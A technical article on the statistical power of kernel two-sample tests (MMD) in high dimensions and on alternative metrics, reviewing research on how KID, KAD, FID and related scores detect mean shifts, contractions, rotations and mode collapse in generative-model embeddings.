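For a bounded kernel, the error in the estimated squared MMD is, with high probability, at most a constant times 1/√n, and the constant doesn't depend on the dimension. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that people misread this bound as a guarantee of power. An estimate accurate to within 0.001 can still be useless for testing if the true value is 0.0001.

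They also show how the choice of example can hide the problem. Suppose that P is a standard normal distribution centred at the origin and Q is the same distribution with its mean moved to either (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). With the second mean, each added dimension provides more evidence that P and Q differ. Gretton and colleagues used this mean and found that power hardly depended on dimension. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed as dimension rises, which the first mean does. This divergence measures how much evidence each output provides, on average, to someone who knows both distributions.

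With that choice, and a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is approximately

‖a − b‖² / [σ²(1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1)]

If the bandwidth σ grows like √d, as it does under the median heuristic, this falls like 1/d. It falls exponentially in a power of d if σ grows more slowly, and faster than 1/d if σ grows faster. In their simulations, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, both for this shift and for a change in one coordinate's variance from 1 to 4. The median heuristic gave the highest power for the shift.

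For Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, they report that the median heuristic makes the MMD exponentially small and that a bandwidth proportional to d is best. The MMD is this small partly because they apply the heuristic to Euclidean distances, which grow like √d, while their kernel uses the sum of absolute differences, which grows like d. The median of those sums would have given a bandwidth of the right order.

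A falling MMD doesn't by itself mean falling power, because the noise falls with dimension as well. At the median bandwidth the noise is proportional to 1/(n√d), and for a mean shift of length δ the true value equals it at

n ≈ 2√2 · √d / δ²

Quadrupling the dimension therefore only doubles the required sample size. The change in a single variance is much harder to detect and requires n of about 0.84 · d^(3/2). In 768 dimensions, that is about 18,000 samples, compared with 78 for the mean shift of length 1.

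### Which differences can a given sample reveal?

Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study permutation tests when there are far more dimensions than outputs. They prove that tests using the energy distance or MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel respond mainly to differences in the means and variances of single coordinates. For variances, the tests respond to the total across coordinates, which can stay the same when a generator varies too much in half of its features and too little in the other half. With p dimensions and samples of sizes n and m, the tests reject no more often than their false alarm rate when the sample sizes grow, but slowly compared with p, and the summed squared mean differences and the difference in total variance are both small compared with √p/√(nm).

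The fair coin and the normal distribution both have mean 0 and variance 1, and in one dimension a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gave them a squared MMD of 0.044. If each output instead has 500 independent coordinates, all coin tosses in one sample and all normal draws in the other, the squared MMD at the median bandwidth is about 10⁻⁸. The noise doesn't shrink to that size until each sample has about 4 million outputs, even though a person could tell from a single output which sample it came from.

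Zhu and Shao simulated this comparison in 500 dimensions with samples of 70 and 30, replacing a growing share of the normal coordinates with coin tosses. The energy distance and the Gaussian and Laplace kernels gained no power as the share grew, but a version of the energy distance that sums absolute differences instead of using Euclidean distance did gain power. This version equals the sum of the energy distances between single coordinates, so it responds to any difference in how a coordinate is distributed. However, it is zero whenever all the single coordinates have matching distributions, even if they depend on each other differently. That makes it worse than the usual energy distance in low dimension, but in high dimension the usual one can rarely detect such dependence either. When Zhu and Shao kept every coordinate a fair coin toss but made the coordinates identical in pairs, all of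 these tests had low power. The version with absolute differences also did best on two of three real data sets, records of kitchen appliances' electricity use and of earthquakes. On the third, spectra of fruit purées, every test had high power with small samples.

*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), by Chakraborty and Zhang, covers the case where the sample size stays fixed while the dimension grows without limit. In that case, the energy distance and MMD can detect only differences in the means and total variance.

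Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, let the sample size and the dimension grow together and work out which moments become detectable at which rate. They expand the kernel around the typical squared distance between outputs. The leading part of the squared MMD depends on the means and total variances, the next on the full covariance matrices, and later parts on higher moments. Each part is smaller than the last by some power of p, so it stays below the noise until the total sample size N grows fast enough. The last two columns put two common embedding sizes into their rates:

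| If N grows more slowly than | MMD mainly detects differences in | Rate at p = 768 | Rate at p = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | means and total variance | 28 | 45 |
| p^(3/2) | means and covariances | 21,000 | 93,000 |
| p^(7/2) | the first four moments | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |

These growth rates leave out constants, so they are unsuitable as cut-offs. The coin and the normal distribution first differ in the fourth moment, and the required sample grows like p^(3/2), but with a constant of about 360. A large enough difference in covariance, however, can be detectable with far fewer than p^(3/2) outputs.

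Yan and Zhang also show that the noise approaches a normal distribution when both N and p are large, whereas in a fixed dimension it is a skewed, weighted sum of squared normal variables. Under the normal approximation, power at the 5% level is the probability that a standard normal variable is below r − 1.64, where r is the true squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For the change in spread in 768 dimensions, at the median bandwidth, this formula gives a power of 11% with 500 outputs per sample and 49% with 2,000. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured 10% and 46%.

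The theory assumes that each output is a linear mixture of independent components and that no direction's variance grows with the dimension. Embeddings may not meet these assumptions. Their entries are often correlated, so the number of entries is a poor guide to their effective dimension. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski put the effective dimension of one set of 2,048-entry image embeddings at about 266. They also found that effective dimension alone doesn't determine the test's power, because cutting those embeddings down to 16 components left the median-bandwidth test almost as weak as before.

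### Changes in spread that cancel

Chen offers a more direct explanation of why MMD is weak against changes in spread. The estimator adds the average similarity within the first sample to the average similarity within the second. When one sample is more spread out, its average falls and the other stays high, so relative to the similarity across the samples the two move in opposite directions. In high dimension these movements are nearly equal in size. For the change in spread in 768 dimensions, at the median bandwidth, the averages are:

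- 0.60673 within the original distribution,
- 0.59901 within the more spread-out one,
- 0.60286 across the two.

The first is 0.0039 above the third and the second is 0.0038 below it. Adding them leaves a squared MMD of 0.000025.

Subtracting the two within-sample averages instead gives 0.0077. About 60 outputs per sample are enough to detect that difference with 80% power, compared with about 3,000 for the MMD. Chen uses a standardized version of this difference as a second statistic. Its sign shows which sample is more spread out, and so whether a generator has too little variety or too much. The cubic kernel of the Kernel Inception Distance has the same weakness as the Gaussian kernel. In Chen's experiments with 100 dimensions and 100 outputs per sample, the cubic kernel's power stayed below 25% even when the spread shrank by a quarter.

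A pure shift of the mean leaves the difference between the within-sample averages at zero, so this difference can't replace MMD. Chen therefore combines the two statistics and computes both at two bandwidths, the median distance and 0.175 times the median distance. The narrower bandwidth corresponds to about 0.03 times the median squared distance, within the range that worked best in the 768-dimensional simulation.

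## Do other integral probability metrics avoid these problems?

Other classes of test functions solve some of these problems, usually at a price in samples. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, compare several of the standard choices and work out how to estimate them. The main alternatives to MMD are:

- **Total variation** allows every function with values between 0 and 1, so it detects any difference at all. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance.)
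- **The Dudley metric**, or bounded Lipschitz metric, allows functions whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. It also separates any two distributions, and it tracks weak convergence.
- **Wasserstein-1** limits the slope to 1 but not the height. It therefore detects differences in the mean that weak convergence misses.
- **Sliced Wasserstein** projects all outputs onto a random line, computes Wasserstein-1 there, and averages over many directions. It is zero only for equal distributions, because the projections in all directions together determine a distribution.
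- **Neural-network distances** allow the functions that a network of a given size can compute, and detect only what such a network can express.
- **The quantum probability metric**, which McCarty proposes as a replacement for MMD, uses a larger class of functions built from a kernel. It separates any two distributions if the kernel is characteristic.

The error rates below are for outputs in a bounded region, and d is the dimension.

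| Metric | Complete on an unbounded space? | Effect of moving a share ε of outputs very far away | Estimation error with n outputs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | no | at most 1.41ε | n^(−1/2) | n² |
| Total variation | yes | at most ε | does not shrink for continuous outputs | a search for exact matches |
| Dudley | yes | at most 2ε | n^(−1/d) for d > 2 | a linear program |
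| Wasserstein-1 | yes, if the average of ‖x‖ is finite | ε times the distance moved | n^(−1/d) for d > 2 | about n³ |
| Sliced Wasserstein | yes, under the same condition | proportional to ε times the distance moved | n^(−1/2) | n log n per direction |
| Network with p parameters | depends on the networks | at most ε | about √(p/n), ignoring logarithms | training a network |
| Quantum probability metric | yes | at most ε | close to n^(−1/2) under conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues | n³ |

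### What the larger classes detect

Three earlier examples show how much the choice of class matters. The first compares generators A and B, which each choose uniformly from 10,000 numbers, with no numbers in common. The second moves 1% of a standard normal distribution to the value 10,000. The third adds the fine ripple with ω = 6 to a standard normal distribution. Both kernel distances use σ = 1.

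| | MMD | Quantum metric | Total variation | Dudley | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.014 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 1% moved to 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 100 |
| Fine ripple | 0.0013 | about 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| Largest possible value | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no limit |

Only Wasserstein-1 reflects how far the 1% moved. Even so, a permutation test based on it can't detect a single extreme output.

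As ω grows, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the rippled distribution and the normal one falls only in proportion to 1/ω, whereas MMD falls exponentially in ω². Two samples of about 300 points from the same normal distribution are, on average, as far apart in Wasserstein-1 as the rippled distribution is from the normal one. For MMD at σ = 1, the corresponding sample size was 430,000.

The alternatives also handle escaping probability better. In the earlier example of a training run whose standard deviation s doubles at every checkpoint, the MMD between successive checkpoints fell to 0.013, which could make the run look as though it had converged. Total variation stays at 0.32 and Wasserstein-1 grows as 0.8s, so neither would give that impression.

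The Dudley metric is complete because its test functions can cover a larger region without being scaled down further. For example, a function can equal 1 on a region holding nearly all of one distribution's probability and slope down to 0 outside it. Half of this function satisfies the Dudley limit however large the region is. Any distribution close to the first in the Dudley metric must then have most of its probability in or near that region, which prevents escape. The Gaussian kernel's function space contains similar functions, but on the number line their norm grows with the square root of the region's length, so MMD gives them less weight as the region gets longer.

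The Wasserstein-1 distance from P to a generator that always outputs 0 is the average of ‖x‖ under P. If the distributions in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, these averages stay bounded, so probability mass can't escape to infinity. The same argument works for sliced Wasserstein, up to a constant factor. Total variation is also complete, but a sequence can converge weakly without converging in total variation. These results are consistent with McCarty's incompleteness theorem, which covers only distances from reflexive spaces.

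### Why total variation is always maximal between raw samples

If two samples of photographs have no image in common, total variation allows a function that equals 1 on every image in the first sample and 0 on every image in the second. The function's averages over the two samples then differ by 1, the largest possible value. With continuous outputs, exact repeats have probability zero, so this happens for any two samples, even if both come from the same generator. A permutation test doesn't fix this, because every shuffle of the labels also gives 1, so the p-value is always 1.

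More data doesn't help either. A sample of a million continuous outputs is still at total variation distance 1 from the distribution that produced it, because the set of sampled points has probability 1 under the sample and 0 under the distribution. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also cite a result by Devroye and Györfi that, for every method of estimating a distribution from data, there is some distribution on which the method's total variation error stays above a fixed level at every sample size. Estimation requires either assumptions about the distributions or outputs that repeat, such as one-word answers.

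MMD can still give a lower bound on total variation. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, total variation is at least MMD/√2, so a true MMD of 0.014 means the two models differ by at least about 0.01 in the probability of some event. Generators A and B show that MMD gives no useful upper bound.

### The cost in samples

Wasserstein-1 and the Dudley metric avoid total variation's problem by limiting the function's slope. Sriperumbudur and colleagues compute Wasserstein-1 from two samples with a linear program. It assigns a number to each pooled output to maximize the gap between the two samples' average numbers, while ensuring that the numbers for any two outputs differ by no more than the distance between those outputs. For samples of equal size, the maximum gap equals the smallest average distance possible when each output in one sample is paired with a different output in the other.

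Those pairs get close only when the samples are dense, which takes far more outputs in high dimensions. On a bounded convex region in d dimensions, Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the error with n outputs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) for d = 1, n^(−1/2) log n for d = 2 and n^(−1/d) for d > 2. *Kernel Trace Distance* (Castellanos, Korba and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the error for Wasserstein distances can shrink no faster than n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many outputs, which is about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and 10²³¹ times as many in 768. If the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the rate depends on the dimension of that surface instead.

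*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* presents MMD with a bounded kernel as an alternative to Wasserstein-1 because it keeps its n^(−1/2) convergence rate in any dimension, but that rate doesn't guarantee statistical power.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, show that the Wasserstein-1 distance between a distribution and a sample from it can be large. They take a normal distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so that a typical output has length about 1. In high dimension, this distance is at least 1.1 unless the sample size grows faster than any polynomial in d.

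A collapsed generator can therefore get a better score than a perfect one. Suppose d = 768 and each sample has 1,000 outputs. A generator with exactly the right distribution gets an estimated Wasserstein-1 distance of about 1.3, because even the best pairing leaves outputs that far apart. A generator that always outputs 0 gets about 1.0, the average length of a real output. By contrast, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD at the median bandwidth is near zero for the perfect generator and about 0.05 for the collapsed one.

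The permutation test corrects this mistake. Shuffling the collapsed generator's outputs together with the real ones gives new samples that each contain about 500 zeros. These zeros pair up at distance zero, so the distance between the samples falls to about 0.67. The original value of 1.0 is far above that, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. A slow convergence rate makes the value of a distance hard to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily make a test based on that distance weak.

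Wasserstein-1 distance can also make a generator that only copies look accurate. If a generator stores the real sample and replays it, its distance to that sample is close to zero, even though its distance to the true distribution is above 1 by Arora and colleagues' result.

Sliced Wasserstein avoids the slow rate because it only estimates distances on a line, but projecting onto a line can obscure differences. In the earlier comparison of 500 fair coin tosses with 500 standard normal draws, the full Wasserstein-1 distance is about 14, the average distance from a normal draw to the nearest corner of the cube where the coin tosses lie. But a projection onto a random line adds up 500 small contributions and is almost normal in both cases, so the sliced distance is only about 0.0008. Estimating the full distance doesn't solve the problem, because with 1,000 outputs per sample the estimate is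 about 29 whether the two distributions are the same or not.

### Networks of limited size can't detect missing variety

The network that scores outputs in a GAN also defines an IPM, which is the largest gap in average score between real and generated outputs that any network of that design can achieve, if scores lie between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues call it the neural net distance and prove that it can be small despite mode collapse. For a network with p parameters, some generator with only about p/ε² different outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, has a distance of at most ε from the real distribution.

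The generator is simply a stored random sample of m real outputs, which it replays with equal probability. The proof has three steps:

1. For any one network, the average score over the m stored outputs is close to its average over the whole distribution. The chance of an error above ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²).
2. Networks with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores. It is therefore enough to check a finite collection of networks, whose size grows roughly like (p/ε)^p, ignoring constants.
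3. Once m is larger than a constant times p log(p/ε)/ε², the chance that any network in the collection has an error above ε is tiny.

Giving the network more real data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. The result doesn't show that training will find such a generator, though Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up study that observed the lack of diversity in practice. The bound can also be large. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million outputs, more variety than many image collections contain. A generator with far fewer outputs might also fool the network, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

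The corresponding result for MMD is sharper. If k(x, x) = 1, the expected squared MMD between a distribution and a stored sample of m outputs from it is (1 − ‖μ‖²)/m, where μ is the distribution's mean embedding. A generator that only outputs a stored sample of 10,000 photographs therefore typically has an MMD of at most about 0.01 from the full distribution of photographs, whatever the dimension or bandwidth.

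Any metric that can be estimated accurately from few samples has this weakness. If m samples are usually enough to get within ε of a distribution, then a generator that replays m stored samples is usually within ε of it too. In high dimension, the Wasserstein-1 distance between such a generator and the true distribution stays large because samples converge slowly to the distribution, which also makes the distance impractical to estimate accurately. Searching for duplicates, like the matching pairs that exposed generators A and B, is a more practical way to detect such a generator.

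### How the quantum probability metric works

McCarty keeps the kernel but changes how the differences add up. For a Gaussian kernel K with bandwidth σ, the construction goes as follows:

1. Take the square root of the kernel, which is another Gaussian kernel, with bandwidth √2·σ. It assigns each output x a vector v(x) of length 1, and the inner product of v(x) and v(y) is √K(x, y).
2. Replace each vector with the rank-one operator v(x)v(x)ᵀ, which projects onto the direction of v(x). The inner product of two of these operators is K(x, y).
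3. Average the operators over each distribution. Each average has non-negative eigenvalues that sum to 1. Physicists describe quantum states with operators of this kind, which explains the name.
4. Subtract one average from the other and find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the difference.

The two distances are then

MMD = √(Σ λᵢ²)

quantum probability metric = ½ Σ |λᵢ|

If each of two generators always produces one fixed output, the difference has only two nonzero eigenvalues, and the distances agree up to a factor of √2. The distances diverge when the difference is spread over many directions. For generators A and B, it has 10,000 eigenvalues of almost exactly 1/10,000 and another 10,000 of almost exactly −1/10,000. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.014, but half the sum of their absolute values is 1.

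To compute the metric from samples, one fills a matrix G with the values of √K for all pairs of pooled outputs, multiplies each row by 1/n if its output came from the first sample or by −1/m if it came from the second, and finds the eigenvalues of the result. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of outputs for filling the matrix, and with the cube for finding the eigenvalues. For 2,000 pooled images, these are on the order of 4 million and 8 billion operations. A permutation test with this metric also has to compute new eigenvalues after every shuffle, whereas a test with MMD only has to regroup the same kernel values and add them up again.

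Castellanos and colleagues published the same distance earlier in 2025, without the factor of ½. They show that MMD shrinks when a small error is repeated across separate kinds of output. In their example, two normal distributions differ by a shift of 0.3 in each of two coordinates, and a second, distant pair differs by the same shift. With 100 samples per distribution and exact copies of them for the second pair, the squared MMD falls from 0.0253 for one pair to 0.0127 for the mixture, while their distance stays at 0.5992. With r well-separated kinds of output, the squared MMD falls to 1/r of its value for one kind. The noise also falls, by a factor of roughly √r, so the required sample size grows only in proportion to √r.

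Their experiment on contaminated data is harder to interpret. They tried to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, which was 1, from 100 values, 10% of which came from a distribution centred on 20. They drew 10,000 candidate means and kept those whose simulated data came within a threshold distance of the real data. At a threshold of 0.25, they kept 2,964 candidates using MMD, with a mean squared error of 1.29, and 58 using the new distance, with an error of 0.03. But the two distances have different scales, so the same threshold is not equally strict for both. At 0.05, the error using MMD was 0.19, and no candidates met the threshold using the new distance.

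The new metric still depends on the bandwidth. It is at most the total variation, and at least the total variation that remains after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√2 to each coordinate of every output. Noise of that size almost erases the fine ripple, which is why the metric gives only about 0.001 for it, no better than MMD when each is measured relative to its maximum. The metric also fails if the bandwidth is so narrow that the kernel scores all sampled outputs as unrelated, because it then equals 1 for any two samples, as total variation does.

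Estimation is also harder than for MMD. Castellanos and colleagues prove an error rate close to n^(−1/2), with no explicit dependence on dimension, if the eigenvalues of the averaged operator decay exponentially. If they decay like i^(−α), the rate is n^(−1/2 + 1/(2α)), which is very slow for α near 1. Dimension can still affect the rate indirectly, because eigenvalues generally decay more slowly when the data vary in more directions.

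### The experiment on faces

McCarty tested the new metric by training image generators to minimize either it or MMD, with everything else the same. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, tests with each metric distinguished its own generator's images from real ones. The average p-value was about 0.006 for MMD and at most 0.001 for the new metric.

The results differed more on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. McCarty reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels in colour, or 12,288 numbers per image, and trained each generator on 180,000 of them. The kernel was a Gaussian with a bandwidth of half the median distance between images. Each test compared 1,000 real images with 1,000 generated ones and used 1,000 shuffles, and McCarty averaged the p-values over 30 runs:

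| Generator trained with | Tested with | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | MMD | about 0.23 |
| MMD | quantum probability metric | 0.001 or less |
| Quantum probability metric | quantum probability metric | 0.001 or less |

Many of the images from the MMD-trained generator had bizarre artefacts, so a person could tell them from photographs at a glance. The second row shows that 1,000 images were enough to detect the difference, so the first test failed because of the statistic it used.

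McCarty suggests that MMD's test functions detect differences along only a limited number of dimensions. This fits the results better than McCarty's preferred explanation, that the functions have to vanish at infinity and so leave parts of a high-dimensional space unmonitored. That explanation can't be the whole reason, because the pixel values lie between −1 and 1. The images therefore form a compact set, where MMD is complete and probability can't escape to infinity. The Gaussian kernel's functions can also approximate any continuous function on that set, including constants. At the bandwidth McCarty used, two images at the median distance have a similarity of e⁻², or about 0.14, so the functions don't fall to zero between typical images.

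Low power is the more likely cause. If the real and generated images had the same distribution, the p-values would average about 0.5, and the average of 30 independent p-values would almost never be as low as 0.23. Together, the 30 runs suggest that MMD did pick up a difference, but one too small for a single test to detect reliably. Under the normal approximation from the previous section, an average p-value of 0.23 corresponds to a true squared MMD of about one standard deviation of the noise. A single test at the 5% level would then have a power of about 27%, and raising it to 80% would take about 2,400 images per sample.

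A poor choice of bandwidth doesn't obviously explain the low power. McCarty reports similar results for bandwidths from 15 to 80, where 80 is the median distance. At 15, σ² is about 0.035 times the median squared distance, which is in the range that worked well for changes in spread in the 768-dimensional simulation. But each test used one Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, not a combination of kernels or a pretrained encoder.

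The training also made a miss more likely. The first generator had spent 50 passes through the data reducing the same MMD that was later used to test it, so the remaining differences were the ones this MMD detects least well. Training against a distance doesn't always have this effect, since the test with the new metric still rejected images from the generator trained with that metric. A useful control would be to apply the MMD test to those images. If it detected them easily, that would suggest the training was the main reason for the miss, whereas a failure would suggest the kernel was.

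## What do the kernel scores for images, audio and music miss in practice?

Each standard score for image, audio and music generators uses a fixed encoder and a fixed way of comparing embeddings. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the oldest in this table, and later researchers designed the three kernel scores to improve on it.

| Score | Embeddings | Comparison | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
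| FID | Inception | means and covariances | squared distance |
| KID | Inception | cubic kernel | squared MMD, averaged over random subsets |
| CMMD | CLIP | Gaussian kernel, σ = 10 | squared MMD × 1,000 |
| KAD | an audio encoder | Gaussian kernel, σ = median distance within the reference set | squared MMD × 100 |

FID treats each set of embeddings as if it came from a normal distribution. With means a and b and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q, it equals

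FID = ‖a − b‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^(1/2))

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two normal distributions. Wasserstein-2 resembles Wasserstein-1, but it averages the squared distances that outputs have to move and then takes the square root. Real embeddings are not normally distributed. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% are typically exactly zero.

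FID is also too high in small samples. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 images from each set, while KID was practically zero with 2,000. A developer can therefore lower FID by generating more images. Bińkowski and colleagues chose the cubic kernel for KID because it has no bandwidth to tune and also compares third moments.

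CMMD replaces the Inception encoder with CLIP and also changes the kernel. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) argues that Inception, which was trained on about 1 million photographs in 1,000 classes, represents modern generated images poorly. CLIP was trained on 400 million images with captions.

For audio, *KAD* (Chung, Eu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Gaussian kernel because it is characteristic and so "fully distinguishes between two embedding distributions". The paper also recommends KAD for small data sets because its estimate is unbiased. Neither of these properties guarantees that a test on a few hundred clips will detect a difference.

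### What the default kernels detect with 780 outputs

In October 2026, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured which changes the kernels behind KID and KAD detect on real embeddings. They used five embedding spaces:

- CLaMP 2 embeddings, with 768 entries, of 23,636 folk tunes in written notation
- VGGish embeddings, with 128 entries, of 1,999 audio clips in eight genres
- PANNs embeddings, with 2,048 entries, of the same clips
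- Inception embeddings, with 2,048 entries, of CIFAR-10
- Inception embeddings of STL-10, another photograph collection

In each run they drew two separate samples of 780 from one collection, changed one of them and ran a permutation test at the 5% level. The number 780 is the size of the smallest genre in their written-music data. Write r for the square root of the embeddings' total variance, which is roughly how far a typical embedding lies from the mean. The main changes were:

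- **A mean shift**, which moves every embedding by 0.1r in the same random direction.
- **A contraction**, which moves every embedding a tenth of the way towards the mean.
- **A rotation**, which turns the whole cloud of embeddings about its mean. The mean, the total variance and the variance along each principal axis stay the same, but the axes point in new directions, so different combinations of features vary together.

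Radzikowski and Modrzejewski matched the changes by Wasserstein-2 distance so that a rotation wouldn't be missed simply because it was a smaller change. The distance is exactly 0.1r for the shift and the contraction. For the rotation they used a lower bound on the distance, so the rotated sample was at least as far from the original as the shifted one. They caution that equal distance doesn't make two changes equally hard to detect, or equally noticeable to a listener or viewer.

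The table shows in how many runs each kernel detected the change. For the narrow Gaussian kernel, σ² is 0.05 times the median squared distance.

| Change | Embeddings | KAD's kernel | KID's kernel | Narrow Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | music and audio | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mean shift | CIFAR-10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Contraction | music and audio | 20 of 20 | 0 to 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 on PANNs |
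| Contraction | CIFAR-10 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Rotation | music and audio | 1 to 4 of 20 | 0 to 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 26 of 50 |

The tests in these experiments reported a difference in up to 3 of 20 runs even when nothing had changed, so the default kernels detected rotations hardly more often than they gave false alarms. MMDAgg, the test that combines several kernels, detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs in every space.

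KID's kernel is sensitive to covariance, as its moment identity shows, so the true distance is positive for both the contraction and the rotation. At this sample size, though, it is too small to distinguish from the estimate's noise. The same is true of the distance KAD's kernel gives for the rotation. These misses come from the kernel and the sample size together, not from the embeddings, since other kernels detected the changes in the same embeddings.

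The published scores also barely respond to some of these differences. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski computed KID and KAD with standard software and compared each change in score with the variation between independent splits of the reference data. The mean shift moved both scores by about 9 to 29 standard deviations, but a rotation with the same transport distance moved them by less than one. The contraction moved KAD by 6 to 20 standard deviations and KID by about one at most. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* describes KID values near zero as showing no detectable difference. At 780 outputs per sample, that description would also fit a contraction that KAD's kernel detects every time.

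Real generators seldom rotate the whole cloud of embeddings. In seven comparisons of a model with reference data, five directions accounted for 40% to 87% of the squared covariance difference. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski therefore also tried changing only the leading directions. When they stretched the first principal axis by 30%, KAD's kernel detected the change in 40 to 50 of 50 runs, but KID's detected it in at most 8. A rotation within the top two axes was harder to detect. KAD's kernel detected it in at most 7 of 50 runs and KID's in at most 2, and on CIFAR-10 even MMDAgg detected it in only 21. When only 2% of the music embeddings were displaced, no test detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs.

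### More outputs help one kernel much more than the other

On CIFAR-10, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski had enough images to repeat the rotation experiment with larger samples. They used fewer runs at the largest sizes because of the computing cost:

| Images per sample | KAD's kernel | KID's kernel | Narrow Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
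| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

KAD's kernel therefore misses the difference because the sample is too small, and 10,000 images are enough to detect it. Image researchers can usually get that many, but the audio collection in this study has only 1,999 clips. KID's kernel may be starting to improve at 20,000 images, though five runs are too few to tell.

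The best replacement kernel depends on the encoder. For music and audio, a narrower Gaussian kernel was enough. With 780 images per sample, no Gaussian bandwidth that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried detected the rotation in much more than half of the runs. An exponential kernel based on the sum of absolute differences between entries detected it in 20 of 20 runs, while the same kernel with Euclidean distance detected it in 5 of 20. This fits what Zhu and Shao found for sums of absolute differences. When the embeddings were reduced to their first 64 principal components, the absolute-difference kernel lost its advantage and detected the rotation in 2 of 20 runs.

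### Mode collapse within kinds of output

A generator can produce every kind of output but with less variety within each kind. To simulate this, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski grouped the embeddings into clusters and moved each embedding towards the centre of its cluster, which leaves the overall mean unchanged. KAD's kernel detected the change in 19 or 20 of 20 runs in every embedding space, and the narrow Gaussian and MMDAgg detected it in all of them. KID's kernel detected it in at most 2 of 20 runs at the weaker strength, and in 7 to 25 of 50 runs at 2.5 times that strength.

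In August 2026, Chen found the same weakness when contracting Inception embeddings reduced to 128 dimensions. With 200 CIFAR-10 images per sample, KID had a power of 6% against a 5% contraction, and FID had 8%. In a simulation with 100-dimensional normal distributions, more data helped FID but not KID. With 1,000 outputs per sample, FID's power against a 5% contraction was 75% and KID's was 8%.

FID can even improve when a sample loses variety. Chen compared pairs of mildly and severely contracted samples, and FID gave the severely contracted sample the worse score in only 27% of pairs. KID did so in 64%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

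The FID formula explains the reversal. Suppose that a generator has the right mean and covariance except that all deviations from the mean shrink by a factor c. If T is the total variance, the estimated FID is roughly

T(1 + c² − 2cρ)

where ρ measures how well the two samples' covariance matrices line up. For infinitely large samples ρ is 1, and the best value of c is 1. Chance differences between finite samples push ρ below 1, and the expression is then smallest at c = ρ, so a generator with slightly too little variety beats a perfect one. Chen's results with 2,500 images per sample and all 2,048 Inception features agree with this. FID was 19.43 after a 10% contraction and 19.50 with none.

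### When a kind of output disappears

The default kernels do better when a generator drops whole kinds of output, but mostly because the loss shifts the average embedding. Chen removed two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and compared samples of 200 images. KID detected the loss in 88% of runs and FID in 93%. When half of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet were missing, KID detected the loss in 82% of runs and FID in 94%.

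Radzikowski and Modrzejewski divided each collection into ten clusters and deleted half of the largest one, which moved the mean by 0.036r to 0.055r. The default kernels detected the deletion because it moved the mean. After the researchers shifted the sample back to its original mean, KAD's kernel detected the deletion in at most 8% of runs and KID's in at most 6%.

Subtracting the shift in the mean is artificial, since a real generator that drops a class keeps that shift. A second version of the experiment therefore deleted half of whichever cluster moved the mean least. No kernel test detected this in more than 7 of 50 runs, and MMDAgg did no better than the default kernels. A permutation test with FID's formula detected it in 1 to 4 of 20 runs. The failure isn't specific to the default kernels, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger samples would have let the tests detect the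 deletion.

In this study, the experimenters first replaced the deleted outputs by drawing again from those that remained. The narrow Gaussian and MMDAgg then seemed to detect the missing mode in every run. But this refilling had made 8% to 10% of the sample duplicates, and when the experimenters added duplicates without deleting anything, the same two tests again rejected in every run. The earlier rejections were therefore not evidence that the tests had detected the missing mode.

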